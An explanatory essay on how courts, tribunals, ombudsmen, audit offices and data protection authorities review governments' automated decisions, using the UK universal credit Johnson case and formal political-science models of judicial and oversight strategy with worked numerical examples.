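# How Outside Reviewing Bodies Challenge Government Agencies' Automated Decisions: Legitimacy, Political Capital and Institutional Design

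## Who reviews automated government decisions, and what powers they have

Government agencies use software to decide how much a person receives in benefits, whether someone owes the state money, and whom an official should investigate. People who think such a decision is wrong can turn to bodies outside the agency, such as courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, audit offices and data protection authorities. These bodies have widely different powers, and most cannot force an agency to change its software.

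A British case shows the kind of problem that reaches reviewing bodies. In 2017 Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners for £472 a month, claimed universal credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people on low incomes. Software recalculates the benefit each month from the wages received that month. Johnson's benefit month began on the last day of each calendar month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. When the month ended on a weekend, her wage arrived early, in a period that already included the previous wage. The software then counted two wages in one period and none in the next, as the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) explains. This left her worse off overall because, at 2020 rates, a parent in her position could earn £292 a month before the software deducted 63 pence for every further pound, and she could not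 use that allowance in a month without a recorded wage. On those figures, each early payday cost her about £184.

The Department for Work and Pensions accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no aim of the policy. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, by the legal scholar Meers, recounts its defence that an automated scheme needs simple inputs and that a repair would cost at least £7.35 million. About 85,000 people were in the same position. The court held that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem. The government did not appeal. Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages* describes new rules that, from 16 November 2020, let the department split a double payment between two periods.

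A *technical agency* is a public body, like this department, whose decisions rest on specialist knowledge, data or software that outsiders cannot easily check. An *automated decision* is one made wholly or largely by software. The software may follow fixed rules, as in Johnson's case, or use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data. A *reviewing body* is an institution outside the agency that examines its decisions. A *challenge* is a reviewing body's public finding that a decision or system is unlawful, wrong or unreasonable.

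### Five kinds of reviewing body

Powers vary from country to country, so each column of the table below is based on one legal system or one international standard. The courts column uses English judicial review, the procedure Johnson used. The tribunals column uses Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024. Its founding legislation carries out four recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Overview Administrative Review Tribunal legislation* describes the tribunal's powers, the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* sets out the steps of a review, and the law firm Holding Redlich notes that registrars can obtain authority to order documents and statements of reasons.

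The ombudsman column follows the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a standard from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. The audit column follows INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which the world's national audit offices (supreme audit institutions, or SAIs) agreed among themselves. Data protection authorities in the European Union get their powers from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, reprints the relevant articles in *CHAPTER VI*.

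| | Court | Tribunal | Ombudsman | Audit office | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | English judicial review | Australian statute | Venice Commission standard | INTOSAI standard | GDPR |
| Starts its own inquiry? | No, someone must sue | No, an affected person must apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compels documents? | Yes, within a lawsuit | Yes, within a review | Yes, including databases | Yes | Yes, including access to data-processing equipment |
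| Issues binding orders? | Yes | Yes, on the decision under review | No, but can demand a reply | Usually not; some can impose sanctions | Yes |
| Stops a system? | Can strike down the rule behind it | No, it corrects single decisions | No | No | Yes, by banning the processing of personal data |
| Publishes? | Judgments | Decisions, with a duty to publish those of major importance for policy | Reports | Reports, once the legislature or other proper authority has them | Annual reports and opinions |
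| Who appoints? | The Crown, after selection by an independent commission | The Governor-General, after public selection on merit | Preferably parliament, by a qualified majority | Varies, by a process independent of the executive | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body |
| Who funds? | Ministry of Justice, from money parliament votes | Federal budget | State budget, with adequate funds secured by law | The legislature answers for sufficient funds | Separate public budget, which may form part of the state's |

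The ombudsman and audit columns overstate these institutions' powers because they list what such bodies ought to have. INTOSAI concedes in its declaration that no audit office meets every provision. The GDPR, by contrast, is binding law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has powers similar to those in the GDPR, including bans on processing, fines and referral to the EU's Court of Justice (EDPS, 2021).

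Reviewing bodies rarely have both the power to investigate an agency and the power to issue binding orders. An ombudsman can open an *own-motion investigation*, which needs no complaint or lawsuit, and can search an agency's databases, but can only recommend changes. A court can bind the agency but must wait for someone to sue. Data protection authorities have both powers, but only within data protection law, which governs the handling of personal data and does not cover every way a benefit rule can be unfair. The agency can also contest their orders in court.

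In judicial review, an English court decides whether the agency acted lawfully, whereas the Australian tribunal can use the agency's own powers to reach what it considers the correct or preferable decision. The tribunal can affirm, vary or set aside the original decision, but only for one applicant at a time. Its president can tell ministers about a fault that affects many cases but cannot order them to fix it.

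Even a binding order leaves much of the work to the agency. After the Johnson ruling, another universal credit claimant lost at a lower tribunal in August 2021 and had to appeal. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal judge set aside four of the department's decisions from 2020 as unlawful and sent the claimant's entitlement back to the department to decide again.

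Governments and parliaments can use the items in the last two rows of the table to retaliate against reviewing bodies. The Venice Commission lists budget cuts and narrowed mandates among the threats that ombudsmen have faced. INTOSAI asks for long fixed terms so that auditors need not fear reprisals. It also asks for a right to appeal directly to the legislature when money runs short, though this helps little if the pressure comes from the legislature.

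### What automation changes

An error in a software rule affects every claimant with the same facts, unlike a clerk's misreading of one payslip, and may continue without anyone noticing that the cases are related. Scale can help a challenge, and Meers counts the 85,000 people affected among the factors that persuaded the Court of Appeal. But scale also gives the agency its best defence. A lower court had read the regulations as requiring officials to work out which month a wage belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading because, with millions of awards to make each month, it would have undermined the automated calculation that parliament intended. The claimants won on the narrower ground that the minister should have written an exception.

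A reviewer also needs to know why the software produced its answer. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes two obstacles. A machine-learning model may weigh so many factors that even experts struggle to follow it, or a company may withhold the workings of a simpler model as a trade secret. A contract clause or court order can require the company to disclose a trade secret, but a reviewer may still not understand a very complex model after it is disclosed. Johnson's case involved neither obstacle, because the rule was public and anyone could trace the fault by checking dates on a calendar. It is therefore a poor guide to how a court would handle a statistical risk score.

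The agency also holds the data, the specifications and the history of design choices, and it decides how much of this to write down. Abiri, drawing on work by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, warns that automated administration can leave records too sparse for a court to examine. In universal credit, employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the reports on for use in calculating the claimant's award. The software normally treats a month without a report as a month without earnings. The evidence in Johnson's case showed that the minister had been assured during the system's design that programmers could make it flag large unexpected swings in income, but they never did. Without a lawsuit, people outside the department might not have learned of this.

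Reviewers can reject technical claims. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the judgment, did not accept that it was impossible to program the system to recognise a clash between payday and the end of the benefit month. The department later changed the rules, which supports her view.

### Legitimacy, support and the choice to intervene

A body has *normative legitimacy* if its power is in fact justified. An agency that uses software to take money the law does not allow it to take lacks that justification, even if every claimant pays without complaint. A body has *perceived legitimacy* if people believe that it has the right to decide and that others should obey it. A claimant who accepts losing at a tribunal because the hearing was proper is treating the tribunal as legitimate in this second sense.

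The public can accept power that is not justified, and *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that automation makes this more likely. People stop questioning systems they use every day, software looks objective, and its owners often keep the details secret. Public acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a system's power is justified. Abiri gives acceptance more weight and treats it as a goal for regulators in its own right, since voluntary compliance depends on it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because acceptance helps predict whether an agency will obey an ombudsman but does not settle whether it should.

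Public backing also comes in two forms. *Diffuse support* is lasting loyalty that survives unwelcome decisions, as when someone who loses in court still opposes a plan to strip the court of its powers. *Specific support* depends on liking recent results, as when a taxpayer praises the audit office for exposing waste but turns against it when it later criticises a programme he favours. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which Abiri cites, found that people comply partly because they regard procedures as proper and not only because outcomes suit them, which is a reason to expect diffuse support to exist.

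Both contribute to a reviewing body's *political capital*, the support it can draw on to get agencies to obey an unwelcome finding and to survive retaliation. An ombudsman with allies in every party can criticise a popular fraud-detection system at less risk than an ombudsman whose budget is already under attack. Formal models of the decision to challenge an agency start from this kind of difference.

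The body can also choose how closely to examine a decision. *Deference* means accepting the agency's judgment without reconsidering the question, as when a court accepts the agency's cost estimate. *Procedural review* concerns how the agency decided, for example whether it told the claimant that her award had fallen and why. *Substantive review* concerns whether the decision, or the model behind it, is right, for example whether two months' wages should ever count as one month's. The Johnson ruling was substantive, but the court still deferred considerably to the minister. It asked only whether the minister's choice lay outside the range of reasonable ones, and called the case one of the rare instances that met this test. In *Caine*, a later dispute over the software's treatment of housing costs that Meers also discusses, the High Court found that the claimant had not met it.

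The legislature partly determines what happens after a finding. *Legislative feedback* is its response to the finding, or the response others expect. The legislature can back the finding, amend the law, change the reviewer's budget or mandate, or stay silent. An *override* is a new law that reverses a finding or removes its effect. For instance, Parliament could have passed an act confirming that double wages count in the month they arrive.

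A single finding can affect the legitimacy of both the agency and the reviewing body. Outside scrutiny can strengthen the agency's legitimacy. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Accountability*, a reference work on regulation, describes periodic review and appeals as checks that lend legitimacy to a regulator's decisions. A critical finding may lower public trust in the agency and raise trust in the reviewer, if people think the reviewer was right. But if the agency ignores an ombudsman's criticism, the public may conclude that the software is unfair and the ombudsman is useless, which damages both institutions. A favourable finding can also do harm if an audit office approves a faulty system it did not understand. The agency then gains unearned public trust, and the audit office risks its own standing if the fault is discovered.

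### Who may authorise an automated system

Software can be accurate and fair even if its operator has no right to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt use the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is used, while legitimacy concerns who holds it. In their example, a person who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does still has no right to take over the account.

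An agency acting under powers that parliament has already granted needs new permission to automate a decision only if automation changes who decides or what they can do. For example, American judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. This gave Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, influence over a decision that had belonged to the state.

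Stone and Mittelstadt test three ways to justify such power. Consent fails in most serious cases. For example, a defendant cannot refuse a risk score and may not understand it. Appealing to reasons that no reasonable person could reject works for basic rights, but it cannot settle detailed choices, such as how many harmless people a system may wrongly flag in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. That leaves democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over the rules, normally through elected representatives whose decisions they can appeal.

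Although voters and legislators do not know how to build software, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that legitimate institutions could authorise automated systems and set their limits while experts settle the technical detail. They compare this to insurance, where legislatures and regulators license insurers, set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, and the insurers calculate the premiums.

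It is hard to separate technical detail from policy. Stone and Mittelstadt say reasonable people disagree about the balance between false alarms and missed cases, yet in practice that balance may be a single number in a program. The start date of Johnson's benefit month also looked like an administrative detail, but it decided whether she lost money. Audit offices face the same difficulty, because INTOSAI's declaration normally limits them to examining how agencies carry out policy, not the policy itself. If engineers can make policy by setting a parameter, a reviewing body that leaves every parameter to the experts will miss some of the decisions that most needed authorisation.

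## When a body without enforcement power challenges an agency: formal models

Danielle Johnson won her case in a court that could bind a minister. An ombudsman who found the same fault in universal credit could only have recommended a repair, and the department could have refused. An ombudsman therefore has to guess how the agency will react before deciding whether to publish a finding. Political scientists and legal scholars have built formal models of this problem. Nearly all of these models describe supreme or constitutional courts, and some of their assumptions do not hold for ombudsmen and audit offices.

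### A decision rule

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose an ombudsman suspects that an agency's software miscalculates benefits, and puts the chance of an error at 0.8. Correcting a real error is worth 10 to her, so a challenge that the agency obeys is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the agency defies her she loses 6, because she looks weak and other agencies will take her less seriously. The inquiry costs 1 either way. Write c for the chance that the agency obeys. She should challenge if

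8c − 6(1 − c) − 1 > 0

This simplifies to 14c > 7, so c must exceed 0.5.

Small changes to the inputs move that threshold a lot. If she lost only 2 when the agency defied her, she could go ahead whenever c was above 0.3. If she put the chance of an error at 0.5, she would need c above 0.64. Once she has finished the inquiry, the resources it used no longer affect her decision and the threshold falls to 0.43, so she should be more selective about opening inquiries than about publishing their findings.

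The rule treats a challenge to a correct decision as wasted effort, although a false accusation could damage an ombudsman more than an agency's defiance would. It also gives a report no value unless the agency obeys, even though claimants might use an ignored report in a lawsuit. Its main weakness is that it takes c as given, when most of the theory is about what determines c.

### When voters side with the reviewer

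Matthew Stephenson, a law professor, looked to voters for the answer. His *Court of Public Opinion* (2004) concerns why people would take the side of unelected judges against a government they elected. The model has a voter, a government and a court:

1. A policy is good for the voter with probability r and bad otherwise. She cannot observe which.
2. The government decides whether to adopt it. It adopts a good policy with probability q and a bad one with probability p.
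3. The court upholds the policy or strikes it down. It has its own q and p, the chances that it upholds a good policy and a bad one.
4. If the court strikes the policy down, the government obeys or defies the ruling.
5. The voter sees what both of them did, revises her estimate that the policy is good, and decides whether to punish a government that defied the court.

Suppose a good policy would help the voter as much as a bad one would hurt her. She then punishes defiance if she thinks the policy is more likely bad than good. The government foresees this, and it obeys if it values staying in office more than the policy.

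If 1,000 policies are proposed and r = 0.5, then 500 are good. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the government adopts 450 good policies and 300 bad ones. A voter who knows only that the government adopted a policy puts the chance that it is good at 450 in 750, or 0.6. An informed court that upholds good policies with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.2 strikes down 90 of the good policies and 240 of the bad ones. Only 90 of those 330 are good, so when the court strikes down a policy, the voter lowers her estimate to 0.27 and backs the court.

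A court that cannot tell good policies from bad might uphold half of each. It would then strike down 225 good policies and 150 bad ones. The ruling leaves the voter's estimate at 0.6, so she backs the government.

The general condition for backing the court, with equal stakes, is

r × q(government) × (1 − q(court)) < (1 − r) × p(government) × (1 − p(court))

The left side is the chance that the government adopts a good policy and the court strikes it down. The right side is the same chance for a bad policy. For the informed court the figures are 0.09 and 0.24, so the condition holds. For the uninformed court they are 0.225 and 0.15, so it fails. Both calculations assume independent preferences, meaning that among good policies, and likewise among bad ones, the court is no more likely to uphold those the government favoured.

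The government's own record matters as much as the court's. If this government adopted only one bad policy in ten, voters would start with a 0.9 probability that a policy is good, and the informed court's objection would lower it only to 0.69. An agency with a very good reputation can therefore defy a competent reviewer at little risk. Ura concludes in *Majoritarian Judicial Review* that voters who suspect their representatives of corruption or bad faith have a reason to support judges who obstruct them, so courts have more room to challenge the government when trust in politicians is low.

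Unequal stakes can change the result too. If a bad policy would harm the voter three times as much as a good one would help her, she should back even the uninformed court, since 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1. That might describe a claimant who could lose her rent money to a faulty debt notice, but it does not describe most voters. A model with a single voter cannot represent a policy that harms a small group, as the fault in Johnson's case did, while saving everyone else a little tax.

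### Whether anyone notices

Vanberg (2004), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, explains why governing majorities often obey court rulings that they may be tempted to evade or limit. Most courts have few means of forcing compliance, and other officials often have to carry out their rulings. In Vanberg's account, the public must support the court, and the setting must be transparent enough for voters to recognise evasion, since they can punish only the defiance they notice.

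For example, suppose a government gains 4 from evading a ruling and loses 10 if there is a public backlash. It obeys only if the chance that voters will notice the evasion is above 0.4. If the court were more popular and a backlash meant a loss of 20, the government would obey at any chance above 0.2. But the court's popularity makes no difference if nobody can tell whether the government complied.

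Schroeder (2018), in *The political dynamics of constitutional review*, lists two quiet forms of evasion: the government can pass a new policy with the same effect, or keep applying the old one through informal agreements. An agency that runs risk-scoring software could do something similar by retiring the score that a reviewer criticised and training a new one on the same data, which few outsiders could detect. The fix in Johnson's case was much easier to check because the department had to publish new rules.

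Epstein and Knight, in *Efficacious judging on apex courts* (2018), summarise an argument by the political scientists Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg that a clear ruling makes non-compliance easier to detect. A court that expects cooperation should therefore write clearly to increase the pressure to comply, while one that expects defiance may prefer to be vague, because open disobedience of a clear order would reveal its weakness. One of their examples is the US Supreme Court's second ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955), which left open exactly what states had to do to end school segregation. An ombudsman faces the same choice when deciding whether to ask an agency to "improve fairness" or to recalculate particular awards by a particular date.

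Most of the American evidence suggests that public support protects courts. Ura cites research in which greater public confidence in the Supreme Court was associated with more acceptance of its rulings by Congress, more resources for the Court, and more rulings against federal laws. But he also notes that his own work with Patrick Wohlfarth found that Congress did more to strip federal courts of jurisdiction when confidence in the Court was higher. These are correlations in one country, and they concern a court that most citizens have heard of.

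### Obeying in order to shift the blame

In the public-backlash account, a government obeys because voters would punish it for defying the court. Under blame deflection, the government instead obeys because the court's decision spares it an unpopular choice, and it can tell angry voters that the judges left it no option.

Hovenkamp (1990), in a *Book Review* of William Lasser's *The Limits of Judicial Power*, calls the Supreme Court a "lightning rod" for Congress. His example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling. While it stood, legislators could criticise it publicly without ever having to vote on whether to ban abortion. Hovenkamp's earlier review, *The Proud Pre-eminence* (1981), reports law professor Jesse Choper's related finding that Congress often avoids constitutional questions and leaves them to the courts.

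The two motives lead to different predictions about unpopular rulings. If governments obey because they fear a backlash, a court that keeps annoying the public should become easier to defy. If they obey to shift blame, a court can become safer from defiance even as it loses popularity, because politicians need someone else to make the decisions that voters hate. An observer who sees only that a government complied cannot tell which motive it had.

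Unlike backlash, blame deflection can also encourage politicians to take risks with policy. *Judicial review and democratic failure* presents a model in which less capable politicians take bold action to look competent. Judicial review can make this worse through a "bailout effect", since a court may rescue them from the consequences of a bad policy. For instance, a minister might announce an aggressive fraud-detection system for the publicity and expect judges to stop it before it does much damage. But in the same model, a court's verdict can also change what the public thinks of the government that adopted the policy, which makes the gamble less attractive.

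### Waiting until the government changes

Reviews take years, and the ministers who chose a policy may have left office by the time a court rules on it. Schroeder builds his model on that delay. A government chooses between the policy it prefers and a safer one the court would accept. The preferred policy is worth 1 to the government, and the court loses 1 if it lets the policy stand. If the court strikes it down, the government suffers political damage, which Schroeder sets at 0.4 in his worked cases, and the court loses k for exposing itself to retaliation. He assumes that k is lower for courts with more diffuse support, because politicians take a greater risk when they attack a trusted court.

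The same government will still be in office to carry out the ruling with probability π. It evades the ruling only if it is still in office and cares a great deal about the issue. If the court is sure that the government cares that much, the court loses 1 by upholding the policy and expects to lose π + k by striking it down. It therefore strikes the policy down as long as π + k is no more than 1. With k = 0.4, the court strikes the policy down if π is at most 0.6, but with k = 0.8 it does so only if π is at most 0.2.

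Usually the court is unsure how much the issue matters to the government. The table shows what happens at each value of π for three of Schroeder's cases. The middle column differs from the first only in the court's estimate of the chance that the issue matters greatly to the government.

| | Strong support (k = 0.4), 0.3 chance that the issue matters greatly | Strong support (k = 0.4), 0.7 chance | Weak support (k = 0.8), 0.3 chance |
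|---|---|---|---|
| Government always picks the safe policy | π up to 0.4 | π up to 0.4 | π up to 0.2 |
| Government fights only on issues that matter greatly, and the court always strikes | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Never |
| Government sometimes bluffs on minor issues, and the court strikes 71% of the time | Above 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.86 | 0.2 to 0.67 |
| Government always picks its preferred policy, and the court upholds it | Never | Above 0.86 | Above 0.67 |

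A government that cares little about an issue may still adopt the contested policy, hoping the court will mistake it for one that would fight. The court therefore strikes down the policy 71 per cent of the time, or 1/(1 + 0.4), which is just often enough that this bluff gains the government nothing on average.

Counting a court's rulings against the government is therefore a poor way to measure its power. At π = 0.5, the court with weak support looks assertive because it strikes down 71 per cent of the contested policies that come before it. Yet the government adopts the contested policy 64 per cent of the time even on issues it cares little about, because the prospect of review hardly deters it. When the court has strong support, at the same π, the government never adopts the contested policy on these minor issues. Much of that court's influence is over policies the government did not adopt,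 which produce no rulings to count.

The model also predicts that even a well-supported court will defer to the government on an urgent issue that dominates politics, because the government that made the policy will certainly be the one to respond to the ruling. Schroeder's example is the euro crisis. In May 2010 Germany passed laws authorising aid to Greece and guarantees for a European rescue fund. Economists, constitutional lawyers and a member of parliament challenged them. In September 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints, holding that it had to respect the legislature's judgment about the risk of having to pay out on the guarantees. The ruling fits the prediction, but the court may also have ruled this way because it thought the laws were constitutional.

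Other courts have also used delay. Epstein and Knight report that the German constitutional court, Britain's House of Lords and the US Supreme Court issued no major rulings on responses to the September 11 attacks until 2004 or 2005, and that Australia's High Court waited until 2007. Courts in Canada and South Africa recognised same-sex couples' rights but suspended the effect of their rulings for 12 to 24 months so that legislatures could respond.

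Delay works poorly against faulty software because an error that recurs every month keeps harming people while the reviewer waits for a better moment. A change of government may not help much either, because the officials who designed a system often stay on and would have to carry out the ruling under a new minister. The Conservatives held office both when Johnson claimed in 2017 and when she won in 2020, and the government still complied. In Schroeder's terms, the government did not care enough about the start date of a benefit month to fight over it.

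### Whether to save political capital

Defiance in one case can make defiance more likely in the next. Choper argued in 1980 that the US Supreme Court therefore "must ration its power of invalidation" (quoted in Hovenkamp), meaning its power to strike down laws. He pointed to widespread non-compliance with the rulings against segregated schools and prayer in schools. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak put the idea in testable form in 1992. As *The costs of policy legitimation (2023)* explains, a court can make an unpopular policy more acceptable by endorsing it, but it uses up some of its legitimacy in doing so. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.

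The decision rule shows what Choper's advice depends on. Suppose the ombudsman from the earlier example has c = 0.6 and knows she will face a more serious case next year, in which a correction is worth 20. Challenging the agency this year is worth 14 × 0.6 − 7 = 1.4 to her. Challenging it next year is worth 22c − 7, which is 6.2 if c is still 0.6.

If every challenge lowers c to 0.5, as it might if controversy always uses up capital, challenging now leaves next year's case worth only 4. The two challenges together bring her 5.4, less than the 6.2 she gets by waiting, so Choper is right. But if winning raises c to 0.7 and losing lowers it to 0.4, next year's case is worth 8.4 after a win and 1.8 after a defeat, for an expected value of 5.76. Adding the 1.4 from this year's challenge gives about 7.2, so she does better to challenge now.

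Lasser denied that capital runs down at all. He found that in the conflicts over slavery, Reconstruction, the New Deal and the liberal rulings of the 1950s to 1970s, hostile speeches in Congress almost never led to curbs on the Court. Hovenkamp finds this no more conclusive than Choper's evidence. Presidents Nixon and Reagan attacked the Court while Democrats dominated Congress, so it never faced a hostile president and a hostile Congress at the same time. On the other side, officials did resist the school rulings, but the Court eventually won, which could be evidence that it used up capital or that it gained some.

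Hovenkamp thinks judicial review can raise or lower a court's political capital, depending on what people think of the law in question. A court can gain support by striking down a statute that most people dislike, such as one that a well-organised lobby obtained for itself. It can also lose support by upholding a statute. He cites opinion polls from July 1989 suggesting that most Americans disliked the Supreme Court's decision to let Missouri restrict abortion. He doubts that anyone can verify a general claim that judicial review uses up capital, because cause and effect are too hard to separate.

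Courts have sometimes acted as though they could build political capital through their choice of cases. After President Yeltsin suspended Russia's constitutional court in 1993, the judges could not resume work for nearly two years. According to Epstein and Knight, they then spent less time on disputes between branches of government and more on cases that might make them popular. An ombudsman could do the same by starting with sympathetic claimants such as Johnson. But claimants who attract less public sympathy, such as those flagged by software as possible fraudsters, would have to wait.

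### What the legislature will let stand

A legislature can override a finding even if the agency obeys it. Spatial models of this threat place policies on a line and assume that each actor prefers policies closer to its own ideal. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan applied this approach to American agencies in *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990).

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how readily an agency's software flags people for fraud checks. The current setting is 6, and a reviewing body with binding powers prefers 2. The legislature can override the body only if both its chambers agree, and one chamber prefers 4 while the other prefers 6. If the body moves the setting to 4, the first chamber has its preferred setting and blocks an override. If the body moves it to 3, both chambers prefer 4 to 3 and pass a law setting it at 4. The body can therefore move the setting as far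 as 4 without being overridden. If both chambers prefer 6, they will reverse any move the body makes.

Overrides take time and may offend voters, so legislators put up with some rulings they dislike. Epstein and Knight call the range of rulings an actor would leave alone its "tolerance interval", and argue that public support for a court widens it. Suppose each chamber tolerates anything within 1 of its ideal point. With the chambers at 4 and 6, the reviewing body can now move the policy to 3, because the first chamber will not act. With both chambers at 6, it can move the policy to 5. Public support thus lets a body achieve more, even when that support has no effect on the agency itself.

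Courts seem to respond to divisions among politicians. Epstein and Knight cite research on Argentina's Supreme Court, which tended to rule for the government when one side controlled it and often defied it when control was divided. They also describe how courts learn other actors' positions. Governments of EU member states can submit written observations to the European Court of Justice, and the side with more observations in its favor is more likely to win. The judges may want to avoid a ruling that enough governments would join together to reverse, though the observations may also contain good legal arguments.

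The legal basis of a finding affects how easily a legislature can undo it. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003), notes that Congress can reverse a court's reading of a statute with an ordinary law but needs a constitutional amendment to reverse a constitutional ruling. Many disputes about benefit software depend on statutes and regulations, so a legislature could override the rulings that settle them.

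A legislature that cannot reverse a ruling may punish the court instead, by cutting its budget or narrowing its jurisdiction. But a weaker court is also less able to deliver rulings that the legislature likes. Whittington therefore expects punishment only if the harm to the legislature from unwelcome rulings exceeds the benefit of welcome ones plus the political damage from attacking the court. If the benefit is 5 and the political damage would be 3, the legislature tolerates the unwelcome rulings until their harm exceeds 8.

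Overrides and reprisals do happen, so Epstein and Knight reject the assumption that everyone can predict everyone else's behaviour perfectly. Under that assumption, reviewers would always stop just short of provoking a response. Yeltsin suspended Russia's constitutional court, and Hungary's legislature refused to reappoint many of the country's first constitutional judges after an activist period. Legislatures have also responded to challenges over government data systems, as in the dispute about Europol's data. Judges misread what politicians want or how far they will go, and some accept the risk of a reprisal because it is likely to be mild.

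### Fire alarms

Legislators can also raise c by helping a reviewing body. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of supervising agencies in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and organised groups complain, and step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because they spend less time on agencies that are behaving well and get credit for helping people with real grievances.

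A reviewing body can serve as one of these alarms. Suppose an agency would accept an ombudsman's recommendation with probability 0.3 without outside pressure. That is too low in the earlier example, where she needs a probability above 0.5 for a challenge to be worthwhile. Now suppose that if the agency refuses, there is a 0.4 chance that a parliamentary committee takes up her report and forces the agency to comply. The chance of compliance rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the challenge becomes worthwhile even though her legal powers have not changed.

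Legislators also benefit, because they learn from the alarm how a law works in practice. Whittington summarises a model by James Rogers in which lawmakers can only predict a law's effects, whereas judges see how it affected the people in front of them. A friendly court can then strike down laws that have failed on the legislature's own terms. His example is from the nineteenth century, when Congress sometimes granted the same parcel of western land to two people. The Supreme Court protected the earlier grants against the later statutes.

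Lawmakers who want this information have to accept some rulings they dislike, since they cannot always tell whether a court struck down a law because it had failed or because the judges disagreed with its aims. The voter in Stephenson's model faces the same problem. Whittington adds that legislative committees and government departments can supply similar information, which makes the court's contribution less valuable. That argument is weaker when the department that runs a system also holds most of the evidence about it.

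Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone notices a problem. Johnson could see that something was wrong by comparing her wages with her benefit payments. A person whom a risk score has selected for investigation may never learn that software was involved, and so would not know to complain about it. Relying on complaints will tend to expose errors that people can see in their own bank accounts and miss errors in how people are selected for investigation. Audits and own-motion investigations are closer to police-patrol oversight and can examine such selection systems without waiting for a complaint.

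### Where ombudsmen and auditors differ from courts

A divided legislature protects a court's order but can leave an ombudsman's recommendation without effect. In the spatial model, the chamber at 4 protects a binding order by refusing to pass an override. But if the agency ignores a recommendation and stays at 6, moving it requires a new law, and the chamber at 6 will not agree to one. The table compares the furthest that each kind of body can shift policy from 6 when the body prefers 2. It assumes that the agency obeys a recommendation only if both chambers would otherwise legislate, and it leaves out tolerance intervals.

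| Position of the two chambers | Result of a binding order | Result of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Both at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both at 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, both chambers would have preferred 4 but did not know what the agency was doing, so the recommendation works as a fire alarm that alerts them. An ombudsman should therefore look for cases in which an agency has drifted away from what most legislators want. A court can also act when legislators disagree among themselves, and a data protection authority is closer to a court in this respect because its orders are binding.

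The backlash argument is also weaker. In the models of Vanberg and Schroeder, voters punish a government for breaching its constitutional duty to obey a court. An agency that rejects a recommendation breaks no law and can say that it considered the advice and disagreed. Deflecting blame is harder too, because a minister can hardly claim that an ombudsman left her no choice. But defiance may also damage an ombudsman less than a judge, since everyone knew that the ombudsman was only giving advice. In the decision rule, a lower c and a lower cost of defiance have opposite effects, and theory alone cannot show which is larger.

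Choper's advice to ration challenges assumes that the reviewing body can choose its cases. The US Supreme Court can, and it accepts under 1 per cent of requests, according to Epstein and Knight. An ombudsman that can open investigations on its own initiative and an audit office that plans its own work have similar freedom. A tribunal that must decide every valid application cannot wait for a better case, though it can still adjust how far it defers to the agency.

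Stephenson's assumption of independent preferences is the hardest to meet when software is involved. An auditor who checks an agency's model with the agency's own data may repeat the agency's mistakes, so her approval should reassure voters less than the simple calculation implies. Her objections can still be persuasive, as long as she objects to bad systems much more often than to good ones. If she objected to 2 per cent of the good systems adopted by the government in the earlier example and 10 per cent of the bad ones, missing the other 90 per cent, an objection would still lower voters' estimate from 0.6 to about 0.23.

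## How review changes what agencies do: models of expertise and effort

An agency that expects a court or an auditor to examine its software may improve the software, write fuller documentation, or drop the project. Review therefore affects many decisions that no reviewing body sees. Several formal models describe this effect. In each, the agency knows more than the reviewer and chooses its policy with the review in mind.

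### Effort that a reviewer can see

Good decisions take work, and outsiders can see only some of it. A court can check whether an agency answered objections, but is worse at judging whether the agency's statistics were sound. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) builds a model on this difference. The model has two players, an agency and an overseer, which could be a court or the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that vets draft American regulations.

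1. The agency decides whether to propose a new policy.
2. If it does, it chooses how much visible and how much hidden effort to put in. Both improve the policy and both cost the agency something.
3. The overseer sees the visible effort, estimates the hidden effort, and upholds or rejects the policy.
4. If the overseer rejects the policy, the status quo remains.

In the model, the agency and the overseer both want better policies, but they disagree about how good a policy must be to beat the status quo. The agency never proposes a policy that it expects the overseer to reject, because the effort would be wasted. If the agency's preferred effort already satisfies the overseer, review changes nothing. Otherwise the agency either does more visible work or gives up. The overseer therefore never has to reject anything, even when review has a large effect.

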